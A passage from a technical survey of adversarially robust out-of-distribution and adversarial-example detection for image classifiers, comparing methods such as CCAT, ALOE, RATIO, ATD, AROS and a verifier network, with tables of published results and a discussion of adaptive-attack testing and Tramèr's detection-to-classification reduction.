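Fading labels can also remove a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose two points from different classes lie exactly ε apart, with 30% of the data at the first point and 70% at the second. An attacker can move either point onto the other. In ordinary adversarial training, the examples at the first point have its own label with weight 0.3 and the other label with weight 0.7, so the network learns the wrong label for 30% of the clean data. In CCAT, the moved examples have labels split equally between the two classes. At the first point, the correct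 class therefore gets a weight of 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65 and the other gets 0.35, so the network can label both points correctly.

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* compares the methods at a threshold that accepts 99% of the clean images each network classifies correctly. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels among images that the attacker can get past the threshold, taking the worst result of several attacks on each image. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the l0 norm is the number of changes. The last row gives the percentage of attacked noise images that the system accepts.

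| Test | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, TRADES | CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis detector | CIFAR-10, CCAT | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 15.5 | 13.2 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| l-infinity 0.03 (training attack) | 62.7 | 43.5 | 94.1 | 68.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 |
| l-infinity 0.06 | 93.7 | 81.0 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 88.4 | 53.1 |
| l2, budget 2 | 98.4 | 70.9 | 90.6 | 52.2 | 99.4 | 29.0 |
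| l1, budget 24 | 98.4 | 96.9 | 97.6 | 58.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 |
| l0, budget 10 | 74.4 | 36.9 | 49.8 | 23.0 | 73.6 | 3.5 |
| Attacked noise | 75.0 | 76.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 86.3 | 0.0 |

These results only partly support the hypothesis. CCAT makes far fewer errors than ordinary adversarial training under the three unseen norms, and it rejects all attacked noise even though it trained on no outliers. But in the most direct test, a larger perturbation in the training norm, CCAT reduces errors by 35 points on SVHN and by only about one point on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 it already fails on 68.4% of images within the training budget, so it has little low-confidence behaviour to extend to larger perturbations. TRADES does better than CCAT in the training norm, though its network had about ten times as many weights.

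CCAT also makes attacks harder to run, so its error rates are less certain. On SVHN, the best single run of an attack produced 23.6% errors, while the worst case over 84 runs was 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%.

In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) later tested CCAT on CIFAR-10 with other attacks. Its accuracy on accepted images was 51.7% under 100-step PGD but 34.2% under an attack that tries several wrong classes. TRADES, with the same kind of confidence threshold, fell only from 57.6% to 53.7%. Much of CCAT's apparent resistance to the training attack on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from PGD failing to find errors.

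### Predicting the probability of the true label

Pang and colleagues try to reject wrong labels rather than attacked images. An adversarially trained classifier labels more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so rejecting every attacked image would discard many correct labels.

The ideal score is true confidence, the probability that the network gives to the true label. Suppose the system accepts only inputs on which the top probability exceeds one half. If the predicted label is right, the true confidence is that top probability, so it also exceeds one half. If the predicted label is wrong, less than half of the probability is left for all the other labels, including the true one, so the true confidence is below one half. The two scores together therefore separate right predictions from wrong ones perfectly.

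Nobody knows the true label when the system is in use, so a small extra network learns to estimate the true confidence. From the classifier's features, it computes a correction factor A(x) between 0 and 1, which multiplies the ordinary confidence:

$$R(x)=A(x)\,\max_k p_k(x)$$

If the network labels an image of a dog "cat" with 70% confidence and gives "dog" 20%, the ideal factor is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and the rectified confidence R is 0.2. If the image shows a cat instead, the ideal factor is 1 and R is 0.7.

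The separation still holds if A has some error, but the confidence threshold is higher. If A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, the confidence must exceed 1/(2 − ξ). For an error of at most 0.1, the threshold is 1/1.8, or about 0.56. When the label is right, A is at least 0.9, so R exceeds 0.9/1.8 = 0.5. When the label is wrong and the confidence is c, the true confidence is at most 1 − c, so R is at most 1 − c + 0.1c, which is below 0.5.

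An operator can't measure the error in A without the true label, and an attacker can search for images on which A is wrong. The measured gains are small. Pang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD and set each threshold to keep 95% of correctly classified images.

| Score used for rejection | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|
| No rejection | 53.6% |
| Ordinary confidence | 57.2% |
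| Rectified confidence | 58.4% |
| True confidence (needs the true label) | 88.8% |

The learned score closes about one point of a gap of more than 31 points, but it still did better than the feature-density scores in the same study. Under 100-step PGD, the AUROC for telling correct labels from wrong ones was 0.78 for rectified confidence, 0.77 for ordinary confidence, 0.61 for a Gaussian mixture and 0.59 for kernel density. Feature density is therefore a weak way to find a robust classifier's errors, even if it helps detect out-of-class images.

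### One loss for training on outliers

Most methods that use outliers minimise a version of the same loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{in}}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim O}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{out}}}L(\theta,x+\delta,t)\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training on the known classes. In the second, O is the set of outliers, t is the label the network should learn for them, and λ here is the term's weight. Setting either budget to 0 removes the attack from its term.

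The label t usually gives every class equal probability. With ten classes, the cross-entropy loss against this label is 2.3 when the network gives each class 10%. If the network gives one class 91% and the others 1% each, the loss rises to about 4.2. Training therefore lowers the network's confidence on outliers, and a confidence threshold can then reject them.

| Method | Attack on known classes | Attack on outliers | Label for outliers |
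|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | None | None | Equal probabilities |
| ACET | None | l2 | Equal probabilities |
| AOE | l-infinity | None | Equal probabilities |
| ALOE | l-infinity | l-infinity | Equal probabilities |
| RATIO | l2 | l2 | Equal probabilities |
| Background class | l-infinity | l-infinity | An extra class |

Hein and colleagues introduced ACET in the paper where they proved their theorem on ReLU networks. ATOM, a 2021 method from the same group as ALOE, changes the collection O by selecting the outliers that the current network is worst at rejecting. It protects only against attacks on outliers.

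### A background class

Sehwag and colleagues gave their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network an eleventh "background" class for outliers. They trained the network on 5,000 outliers, as many images as each CIFAR-10 class has, including attacked versions of the outliers. The table gives the target success rate, in percent, for attacks with a budget of 8/255 and random targets. When the network trained on all four outlier collections, each collection had its own background class.

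| Outliers used in training | MNIST digits | ImageNet | VOC12 | Internet photographs | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 44.9 | 54.9 | 46.3 | 87.9 |
| MNIST digits | 0.0 | 42.9 | 51.2 | 45.4 | 72.2 |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 7.4 | 36.3 | 34.7 | 0.0 |
| VOC12 | 5.1 | 15.8 | 32.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| Internet photographs | 6.6 | 39.1 | 54.5 | 0.9 | 42.3 |
| All four | 0.0 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

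Training on 5,000 ImageNet images cut the success rate for attacks on other ImageNet images from 44.9% to 7.4%. Training on VOC12 instead cut it to 15.8%, so some of the protection transfers between collections, but unevenly. Training on internet photographs from one service almost eliminated successful attacks on other photographs from that service, but barely helped against attacks on VOC12 images. The network may have learned something superficial about those photographs, such as the effect of shrinking them to 32 by 32 pixels, rather than what makes an image unfamiliar.

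More variety didn't always help either. Training on all four collections left the success rate on VOC12 at 31.6%, about the same as when training on VOC12 alone. VOC12 probably remains hard because its photographs of everyday objects resemble CIFAR-10 images more than digits or noise do.

The protection also weakens when the attacker exceeds the training budget. At 16/255, the network trained on ImageNet outliers had a success rate of 39.1% on ImageNet images and 84.8% on VOC12. The network trained on VOC12 resisted most attacks on noise at 8/255 but none at 16/255.

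These rates count only outliers that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The share that an attacker can get accepted under any label could be considerably higher.

### What each term contributes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced ALOE in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* and compared it with simpler versions of its loss, which shows what each term adds. They trained DenseNets on CIFAR-10 and took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small web images. The attacker could change both familiar images and outliers by 1/255.

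| Training | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, both attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial training, no outliers | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Adversarial training with clean outliers (AOE) | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Adversarial training with attacked outliers (ALOE) | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training weakens outlier detection even without an attack, and training on clean outliers as well restores nearly all of that loss. Perturbing those outliers adversarially during training improves detection under attack by another 13 points and barely reduces it without an attack. But ALOE still accepted 54% of attacked outliers at a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images, with a perturbation budget only an eighth of the usual size.

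ALOE is designed to leave some attacks to the classifier. When Chen and colleagues used PGD to fool the classifier rather than the detector, ALOE rejected only 8.9% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. By their definition this is correct, because a slightly perturbed image of a frog still shows a frog. An operator who wants the detector to reject these images needs another method.

*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) tested RATIO, the l2 version of the loss. The number after each method in the table is its l2 budget for known classes. The attacker had a budget of 0.5 against known classes and 1 against outliers. In the detection test, the attacker could change only the outliers.

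| CIFAR-10 training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Adversarial training, 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| RATIO, 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| RATIO, 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 0.96 | 0.84 |

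The outlier term also made the network more robust on ordinary images. ACET reached 52.3% robust accuracy without training on any attacked CIFAR-10 images. RATIO with a budget of 0.25 was as robust as adversarial training with a budget of 0.5, and its clean accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

The improvement also extended to unseen attacks. Against an l-infinity attack of 8/255, RATIO with a budget of 0.5 had 37.7% robust accuracy, compared with 30.6% for adversarial training with the same budget. Against an l2 attack of twice the training budget, the figures were 44.1% and 38.2%. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the outliers act as extra training data, because both loss terms train the network to keep its output constant within a ball. It fits this explanation that RATIO's robustness was highest at the end of training and showed no sign of the robust overfitting that affects ordinary adversarial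 training.

The benefit depends on the dataset. On SVHN, RATIO's robust accuracy was only 0.3 points above adversarial training's at a budget of 0.5, probably because web pictures look nothing like house numbers, so the network learns little about house numbers from them. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC with attacked outliers rose from 0.30 to 0.56, which is still close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

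### Earlier defences at the usual budget

A fair comparison requires the same budget, the same outliers and an attack on the detector's own score. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* They retrained the earlier defences with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and attacked them with PGD at the same budget. The end-to-end attack followed the gradient of the detection score through the whole system.

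The table shows AUROC averaged over eight outside datasets. All rows except those for ATOM and ATD use the highest softmax probability as the score. OSAD is a defence that trains without outliers and learns to reconstruct clean images from attacked ones. ATD is the detector that Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose.

| Method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, familiar images attacked | CIFAR-10, outliers attacked | CIFAR-10, both attacked | CIFAR-100, both attacked |
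|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ATOM | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial training | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| OSAD | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| AOE | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| ALOE | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
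| ATD | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that almost all earlier defences do worse than random guessing, which would give 0.5. When the attacker can change both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, this holds for every earlier method and every detection score they tried. The best combination, HAT with the OpenMax score, reached 0.42 on CIFAR-10. When the attacker can change only one kind of image, HAT, AOE and ALOE stay slightly above 0.5.

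The larger attack budget explains much of the difference from earlier reports. ALOE's AUROC was 0.91 in its own paper at 1/255 and 0.29 here at 8/255, although the networks and outside datasets also differed. An attack on both kinds of image is especially severe because the budgets add up. If an outlier and a familiar image differ by no more than 16/255 in any pixel value, the attacker can make them identical, so no detector can tell them apart.

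Measured robustness also depends on what the attack targets. The original tests of OSAD attacked the classifier, on the assumption that this would also test the detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that OSAD's AUROC was 0.81 under such an attack but 0.54 under an attack on its detection score.

### Learning from generated features

ATD, the adversarially trained discriminator, learns from both real and synthetic outliers. It starts with a HAT classifier and removes the final layer, so that each image becomes a feature vector f(x). A generator G turns random numbers z into artificial feature vectors, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a vector comes from a familiar image. The generator tries to make vectors that the discriminator accepts, while the discriminator maximises

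$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{in}}\log\min_{\delta}D(f(x+\delta))+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{out}}\log\big(1-\max_{\delta}D(f(x+\delta))\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_z\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)$$

In the first term, an attacker makes familiar images look unfamiliar. In the second, an attacker makes real outliers look familiar. These outliers are food photographs from the Food-101 dataset. The third term covers the generated vectors, which need no attack because the generator already makes them to fool the discriminator. The weight α is 0.5.

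The generator can imitate features more easily than images because a feature vector has far less detail. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time. With both kinds of image under attack, the full method had an AUROC of 0.69. The AUROC fell to 0.51 when the discriminator trained without attacks, to between 0.55 and 0.56 when the generator made images instead of features, and to 0.03 when the features came from an ordinary network. ATD therefore depends on robust features and shares their weaknesses. One published HAT model lost most of its robustness under Gaussian noise, so an operator should test the feature extractor on noisy images before using it.

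ATD scores much higher than the other methods, but the attack on it used 100 steps of PGD from a single random start, so its score is an upper bound on its robustness.

### A layer that pulls features back

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, avoid real outliers altogether. Their method, AROS, has four steps.

1. Train a classifier adversarially on the known classes, then remove its final layer to get robust features.
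2. Fit a Gaussian to the features of each class, sample vectors from it, and keep those with a density below a small value β as synthetic outliers.
3. Pass the features through a layer that follows a differential equation, and train it so that small displacements die away.
4. Add a final layer that separates familiar features from synthetic outliers, with orthogonal weights to keep the two groups far apart.

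The differential-equation layer treats the feature vector as the starting position z(0) of a moving point. A small network h gives the point's velocity, dz/dt = h(z), and the layer outputs the point's position after a fixed time. An equilibrium is a position where h is zero, so a point there does not move. It is stable in the sense AROS needs if nearby points move towards it.

In one dimension, the rule dz/dt = −2(z − 5) has an equilibrium at 5. If an attacker pushes a point to 5.5, the point moves back to 5.07 after one unit of time, losing about 86% of its displacement.

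With many features, stability depends on the matrix A of derivatives of h at the equilibrium. Small displacements die away if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. Eigenvalues are hard to control during training, so the loss instead encourages each diagonal entry to be negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This simpler condition guarantees that the eigenvalues have negative real parts. The matrix with rows (−3, 1) and (1, −2) meets the condition, and its eigenvalues are about −3.6 and −1.4.

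The theorem applies only within some unspecified distance of an equilibrium. An attack on the pixels passes through the whole feature extractor first and may push the feature vector far enough that it settles at the wrong equilibrium. Stability also shrinks gradients, for the same reason that it shrinks displacements, so a gradient-based attack may fail even though a harmful perturbation exists.

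The rule for choosing synthetic outliers also looks fragile. Mirzaei and Mathis suggest a density threshold, β, of 0.001, but the scale of a density in many dimensions is arbitrary. For a class with 512 independent features of equal variance, about 97% of vectors sampled from the Gaussian have a density below 0.001 and count as outliers if the standard deviation is 0.26, but only about 2% do if it is 0.23. At 0.26, most of the "outliers" would be typical members of the class. Mirzaei and Mathis report that performance was consistent across several values of β, but an operator with a different network should check how many samples the rule keeps.

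Mirzaei and Mathis attacked both familiar and unfamiliar images with 1,000-step PGD at 8/255. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, AROS reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.38 for the best earlier method. With the roles reversed, it reached 0.67, compared with 0.29. These pairs are hard because both datasets contain small photographs of everyday objects. Each result is for a single pair, so neither is comparable with ATD's average over eight datasets.

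Methods from 2025 are equally hard to rank against these. HALO extends the TRADES loss to outliers, and the sharpness-aware geometric defence aims for a loss that changes little when the network's weights change slightly. Even baseline results differ widely between studies. For networks adversarially trained without outliers, Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC between 0.15 and 0.23 when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were attacked at 8/255. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured 0.46 at the same budget. The two studies used different training methods, detection scores and mixes of outside datasets, and together these choices changed the result by more than many published improvements.

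### Choosing outliers and the cost in accuracy

The best training outliers resemble the in-distribution images but contain none of the known classes. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that ALOE's approach works only when the training outliers are close to the ones the detector will encounter in use. 80 Million Tiny Images suits CIFAR-10 well for this reason, but it overlaps with CIFAR, so Chen and colleagues had to remove the shared images first. Frogs are a CIFAR-10 class, for example, so a frog image left among the outliers would train the network to make low-confidence predictions on frogs.

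An operator can estimate how well the protection will transfer by leaving out one source of outliers at a time, training on the rest and attacking images from the missing source. The VOC12 and internet-photograph results show that testing on held-out images from the training source is not enough. Such a test would have put the target success rate at 0.9% for a network that attackers could fool with more than half of VOC12 images.

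Most of the drop in accuracy comes from adversarial training on the known classes, not from the outliers. The next table shows clean accuracy in tests by Augustin and colleagues, who used an l2 budget of 0.25 for both robust methods.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | RATIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 94.0% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 75.8% | 74.4% |
| SVHN | 97.3% | 96.7% | 96.8% |

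Adding outliers lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points, while adversarial training had already lowered it by up to 5.7. Sehwag and colleagues found a similar drop from the background class, at most 1 point with one collection of outliers and 3.1 with four, and robust accuracy hardly changed. An operator who already has an adversarially trained classifier can therefore add outliers with a fairly small further loss of accuracy.

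ATD avoids even this drawback, because its separate discriminator leaves the classifier's labels unchanged. But it can wrongly reject familiar inputs, and these false rejections can rise sharply under attack. At 8/255, altering only the familiar CIFAR-10 images lowered ATD's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.84, which would block some legitimate users even if there were no outliers.

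## Testing a detector against an informed attacker, and what can be proved

A detector that catches ordinary attacks may fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Measuring how much protection the detector adds therefore requires an adaptive attack, which uses full knowledge of the classifier, the detector and the threshold.

### A test protocol

The operator first sets the detector's threshold using clean images that were not used to train the classifier or the detector, and does not change it after seeing the attacks. AUROC can't replace this step, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds and a system in use has only one. Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommend reporting at least the share of attacks detected when the detector rejects 1% of clean images.

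Next, the operator attacks the classifier and the detector together, searching for an image that gets a wrong label and also passes the detector's threshold. An attack on the classifier alone may produce an image that the detector rejects.

Testing also has to include both attacks that make the detector reject images of known classes and attacks that make it accept images outside those classes. ATD's AUROC, for example, fell much further under both attacks combined than under either alone.

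The operator then checks that the attack is working, since uninformative gradients can keep it from finding harmful perturbations. Carlini and Wagner ran into this problem when they attacked a detector that switches off random units and measures how much the output varies. Their first joint attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. After they changed the loss, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

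*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to detect weak attacks. The tester slightly modifies the network so that an adversarial example is certain to exist, then runs the attack. If the attack doesn't find one, its failure on the original network is only weak evidence that the original network is robust.

Testing a detector's claimed robustness at a very large budget can also show that the original attack was too weak. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) describes an MNIST detector that reportedly missed at most 5% of attacks with an l2 budget of 8.9. That budget exceeds the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often substitute the other digit. The reported attack must therefore have been too weak.

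Finally, the operator reports one combined error. Tramèr counts an image as handled correctly if the system accepts and correctly labels the clean version, and refuses or correctly labels every version within the budget. If a paper gives only separate rates, their sum limits the combined error:

$$\text{combined error}\;\le\;\text{clean classification error}+\text{false rejection rate}+\text{share of attacks missed}$$

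With rates of 5%, 20% and 19%, the combined error is at most 44% if the attack in the test was close to the worst possible. This measure never counts refusing an attacked image as an error, so the operator also has to report the share of known-class images that an attacker can get refused and the share of out-of-class images that an attacker can get accepted.

### What informed attacks do to detectors

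Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six performed significantly worse than their papers had reported, even against attacks not designed to evade them. One detector, which uses the network's inner layers, caught 99% of simple attacks, but against a stronger attack it caught 81% while rejecting 28% of clean images.

Attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector together defeated all ten detectors. Five gave no extra protection, three forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes to the input, and two helped noticeably only on simple datasets.

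Kernel density on the last hidden layer was the most effective detector on MNIST, but it was useless on CIFAR-10, where 80% of attacked images had a higher density than the originals even though the attack was not designed to affect density. Using the same family of attack, Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density in 92.4% of cases. Differences in the networks and attack settings may explain the disagreement, but a score that can change direction between two such tests is a poor basis for rejecting inputs.

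On MNIST, fooling an undefended network took an average l2 change of 2.05, while the joint attack needed 3.81 to get past the kernel density detector as well. People begin to notice changes of that size. Keeping the detector's data secret didn't help, because an attacker who built a density estimate from a separate 5% of the training images succeeded with changes of the same size.

Another of the ten detectors shows why results on MNIST can mislead. The statistical difference it found between clean and attacked digits came from the border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST and which attacks tend to brighten. On CIFAR-10 it found no difference.

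Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, built a more general attack that doesn't need to be adjusted for each detector. It changes a group of images so that the classifier mislabels them while their features follow the same distribution as those of clean images. The table gives FPR95 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with an l-infinity budget of 0.03. The paper appears to count attacks as positives, so FPR95 is the share of clean images the detector rejects when it catches 95% of attacks, and random guessing would score 95%.

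| Detector | Ordinary PGD | Attack that matches clean features |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, penultimate layer | 40% | 95% |
| Gaussian mixture per class, penultimate layer | 34% | 92% |
| Response of the logits to added noise | 56% | 88% |
| Nearest neighbours at many layers | 83% | 90% |

The retinal system also uses a Gaussian mixture as its density model, and its published tests included no joint attack. These results give good reason to expect that the system would fail one.

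A detector that uses more layers is harder to evade, but the attack can still succeed. When Kaya and colleagues matched only the penultimate features, statistical tests on earlier layers, each examining 100 images at once, still detected the attack at least 80% of the time. When they matched all layers, detection fell to 3% or less, and 97% of the images were still classified as their target class.

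Adversarial training helped more because it protected the classifier itself. On an adversarially trained network, only 42% of these attacks reached their target at the same budget. However, the attacks were harder to detect from the network's features. A test that examined 300 images at once detected ordinary PGD every time but the matching attack only 37% of the time.

The same method works on out-of-class images. ReAct, a detector that limits unusually large activations in the penultimate layer, accepted 19% of unaltered house-number images when used with a CIFAR-10 network. After changes of at most 0.01 to the images, it accepted 95% of them, the same share as for CIFAR-10 images.

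### Sixteen detectors and a weaker test

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 detectors that work on an already trained classifier. The attacks started from images of known classes and targeted only the classifier, so the results show how the detectors do only against an attacker who ignores them. One of the attacks, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The table gives the AUROC for four of the detectors.

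| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet ResNet-50, PGD | ImageNet ResNet-50, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.61 |

Most of the detectors failed even this easier test. Against PGD on ImageNet, softmax confidence was almost always higher for attacked images than for clean ones, which made the attacked images look more ordinary. Mahalanobis distance separated the two almost perfectly, but against DeepFool on the same network it did no better than guessing. PGD keeps altering the image after the label changes, which probably moves the features far from any class, while DeepFool stops near the decision boundary. An attacker could therefore evade the Mahalanobis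 detector just by making a smaller change.

Lorenz and colleagues recommend four levels of testing, from strong standard attacks through larger datasets to adaptive attacks. They want every new OOD detector to be tested on at least the first level, but they don't regard resistance to adaptive attacks as the ultimate goal. That is reasonable for a detector meant to catch unfamiliar images, but not for one that has to stop attackers.

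### Signature-guided detection

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) presents a detector designed to withstand joint attacks. It leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the verifier, to check its predictions. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the true label from images that fool the classifier. If the classifier labels an image "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a low probability, the system rejects the image.

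Activation signatures help generate the training attacks. A signature records how a class's clean images typically activate up to 256 selected units in the classifier's later layers. Each attack is optimized to fool both networks while matching the wrong class's signature. The finished system doesn't use the signatures.

The evaluation follows the first two steps of the protocol well. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a threshold for each class on held-out clean images, and the system refused 5.6% of clean CIFAR-10 test images. They then attacked every detector through its own score. The table gives the share of successful attacks on the classifier that each detector accepted at an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

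| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier trained with signatures | 57% | 57% |
| Verifier trained without signatures | 51% | 53% |
| Mahalanobis distance, diagonal covariance | 100% | 97% |
| Highest softmax probability | 99% | 97% |

The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 here, compared with 0.84 in the test by Lorenz and colleagues. Both studies used a ResNet-18 and the same budget. Their covariance estimates differed, but the main difference is that the attacker here took the distance into account.

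The verifier clearly improves on these scores because it was trained against joint attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed that training, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.01. The signatures don't explain the improvement, since the verifier accepted fewer attacks without them, although its own clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower.

An l2 attack with a budget of 3 got past the verifier 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 38% on STL-10, another set of photographs. This budget is six times the usual 0.5, so the CIFAR-10 result reflects the attack's size as well as its unfamiliar norm.

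The evidence on gradients is mixed. Three l-infinity attacks gave almost the same result, but one ends with the same kind of PGD search as another, so the three aren't independent. Vashagh and Razavi-Far planted no known adversarial example, didn't try to make the system reject ordinary images, and tested no out-of-class images.

They don't report a combined error either, but we can estimate it from their figures. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's error was 7.0%, the false rejection rate was 5.6%, and the detector missed 57.2% of attacks. These add up to 69.8%, so the system handled at least 30% of images correctly against this attack. The true share can't be much above 42%, because the attack fooled both networks on more than half of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

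By comparison, a plain adversarially trained ResNet-18 in OODRobustBench had 49.4% robust accuracy at the same attack budget without rejecting any inputs. Its clean accuracy was lower than the 93% of the verifier system's classifier. The verifier therefore suits an operator who can't accept a loss of clean accuracy, but it isn't a substitute for a robust classifier.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

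Tramèr proves a limit on how much easier it can be to refuse an attacked image than to label it correctly. From any detector that is robust at distance ε, one can construct a classifier that never refuses and is equally robust at distance ε/2.

Suppose a detector handles 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at a budget of 8/255. The constructed classifier receives an image that an attacker has changed by up to 4/255. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within 4/255 of it for one the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image.

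For the 90% of images that the detector handles correctly, this always gives the right label. The search always finds an image, because the clean original lies within 4/255 of the received image and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image, but that image is also within 4/255 of the received one and so within 8/255 of the original. The detector is robust up to that distance, so any image it accepts there has the right label. For example, if a pixel's original value is 100 and its attacked value is 104, the search covers values from 100 to 108, all within 8 of the original.

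The constructed classifier is therefore at least 90% robust at 4/255. In 2021, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%, so a claim of 90% detection at 8/255 implied a large advance in classification.

That comparison needs updating as classifiers improve. BDM has 70.7% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.2% clean accuracy, so its accuracy at 4/255 is between the two. An operator should measure the best current classifier at half the detector's budget and use that figure instead of 79%.

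The construction isn't a practical defence, because no efficient method is guaranteed to find an accepted image in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A robust detector might therefore still be feasible if slow robust classifiers are easier to build than fast ones. Tramèr considers that unlikely, because the construction needs no training images beyond the detector's, and a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation does.

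Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier much more robust than the best known. The results for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector at 20/255 implied a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, while the best known classifier had 59%. Most of the 12 claims were based on attacks that ignored the detector. The verifier passes the test, because its 30% to 42% at 8/255 does not imply a surprisingly robust classifier at 4/255, though a result that passes can still be wrong.

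The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector refuses an input if the classifier gives any image within ε/2 of it a different label, so it also refuses clean images on which the classifier isn't robust. A detector built this way from BDM would be robust up to 16/255, but its clean accuracy would fall from 93.2% to about 70.7%. Published proofs fit this relationship closely. One classifier has a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and one detector has a proven combined accuracy of 37% at 8/255.

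The theorem doesn't cover out-of-class images, because it defines error using a true label for every starting image and its construction ends by assigning a label. So even if a detector rejects every handwritten digit, however an attacker alters it, we can't conclude anything about how well the system can classify photographs of frogs. Such detection may still be hard, but the theorem doesn't show that it is. The theorem does apply to shifted images, which have labels, and to any distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality.

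### Proving low confidence around an outlier

A certificate replaces the search for an attack with a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed. GOOD, the method in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, computes an upper bound on the classifier's confidence anywhere in the l-infinity ball around an outlier and trains the network to keep that bound low.

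It does this with interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest possible value of every unit through the network. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.5 and 0.2, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. A unit that subtracts the second value from twice the first outputs 0.8 on the original image. Its highest possible value is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, and its lowest is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. These limits become the inputs to the next layer.

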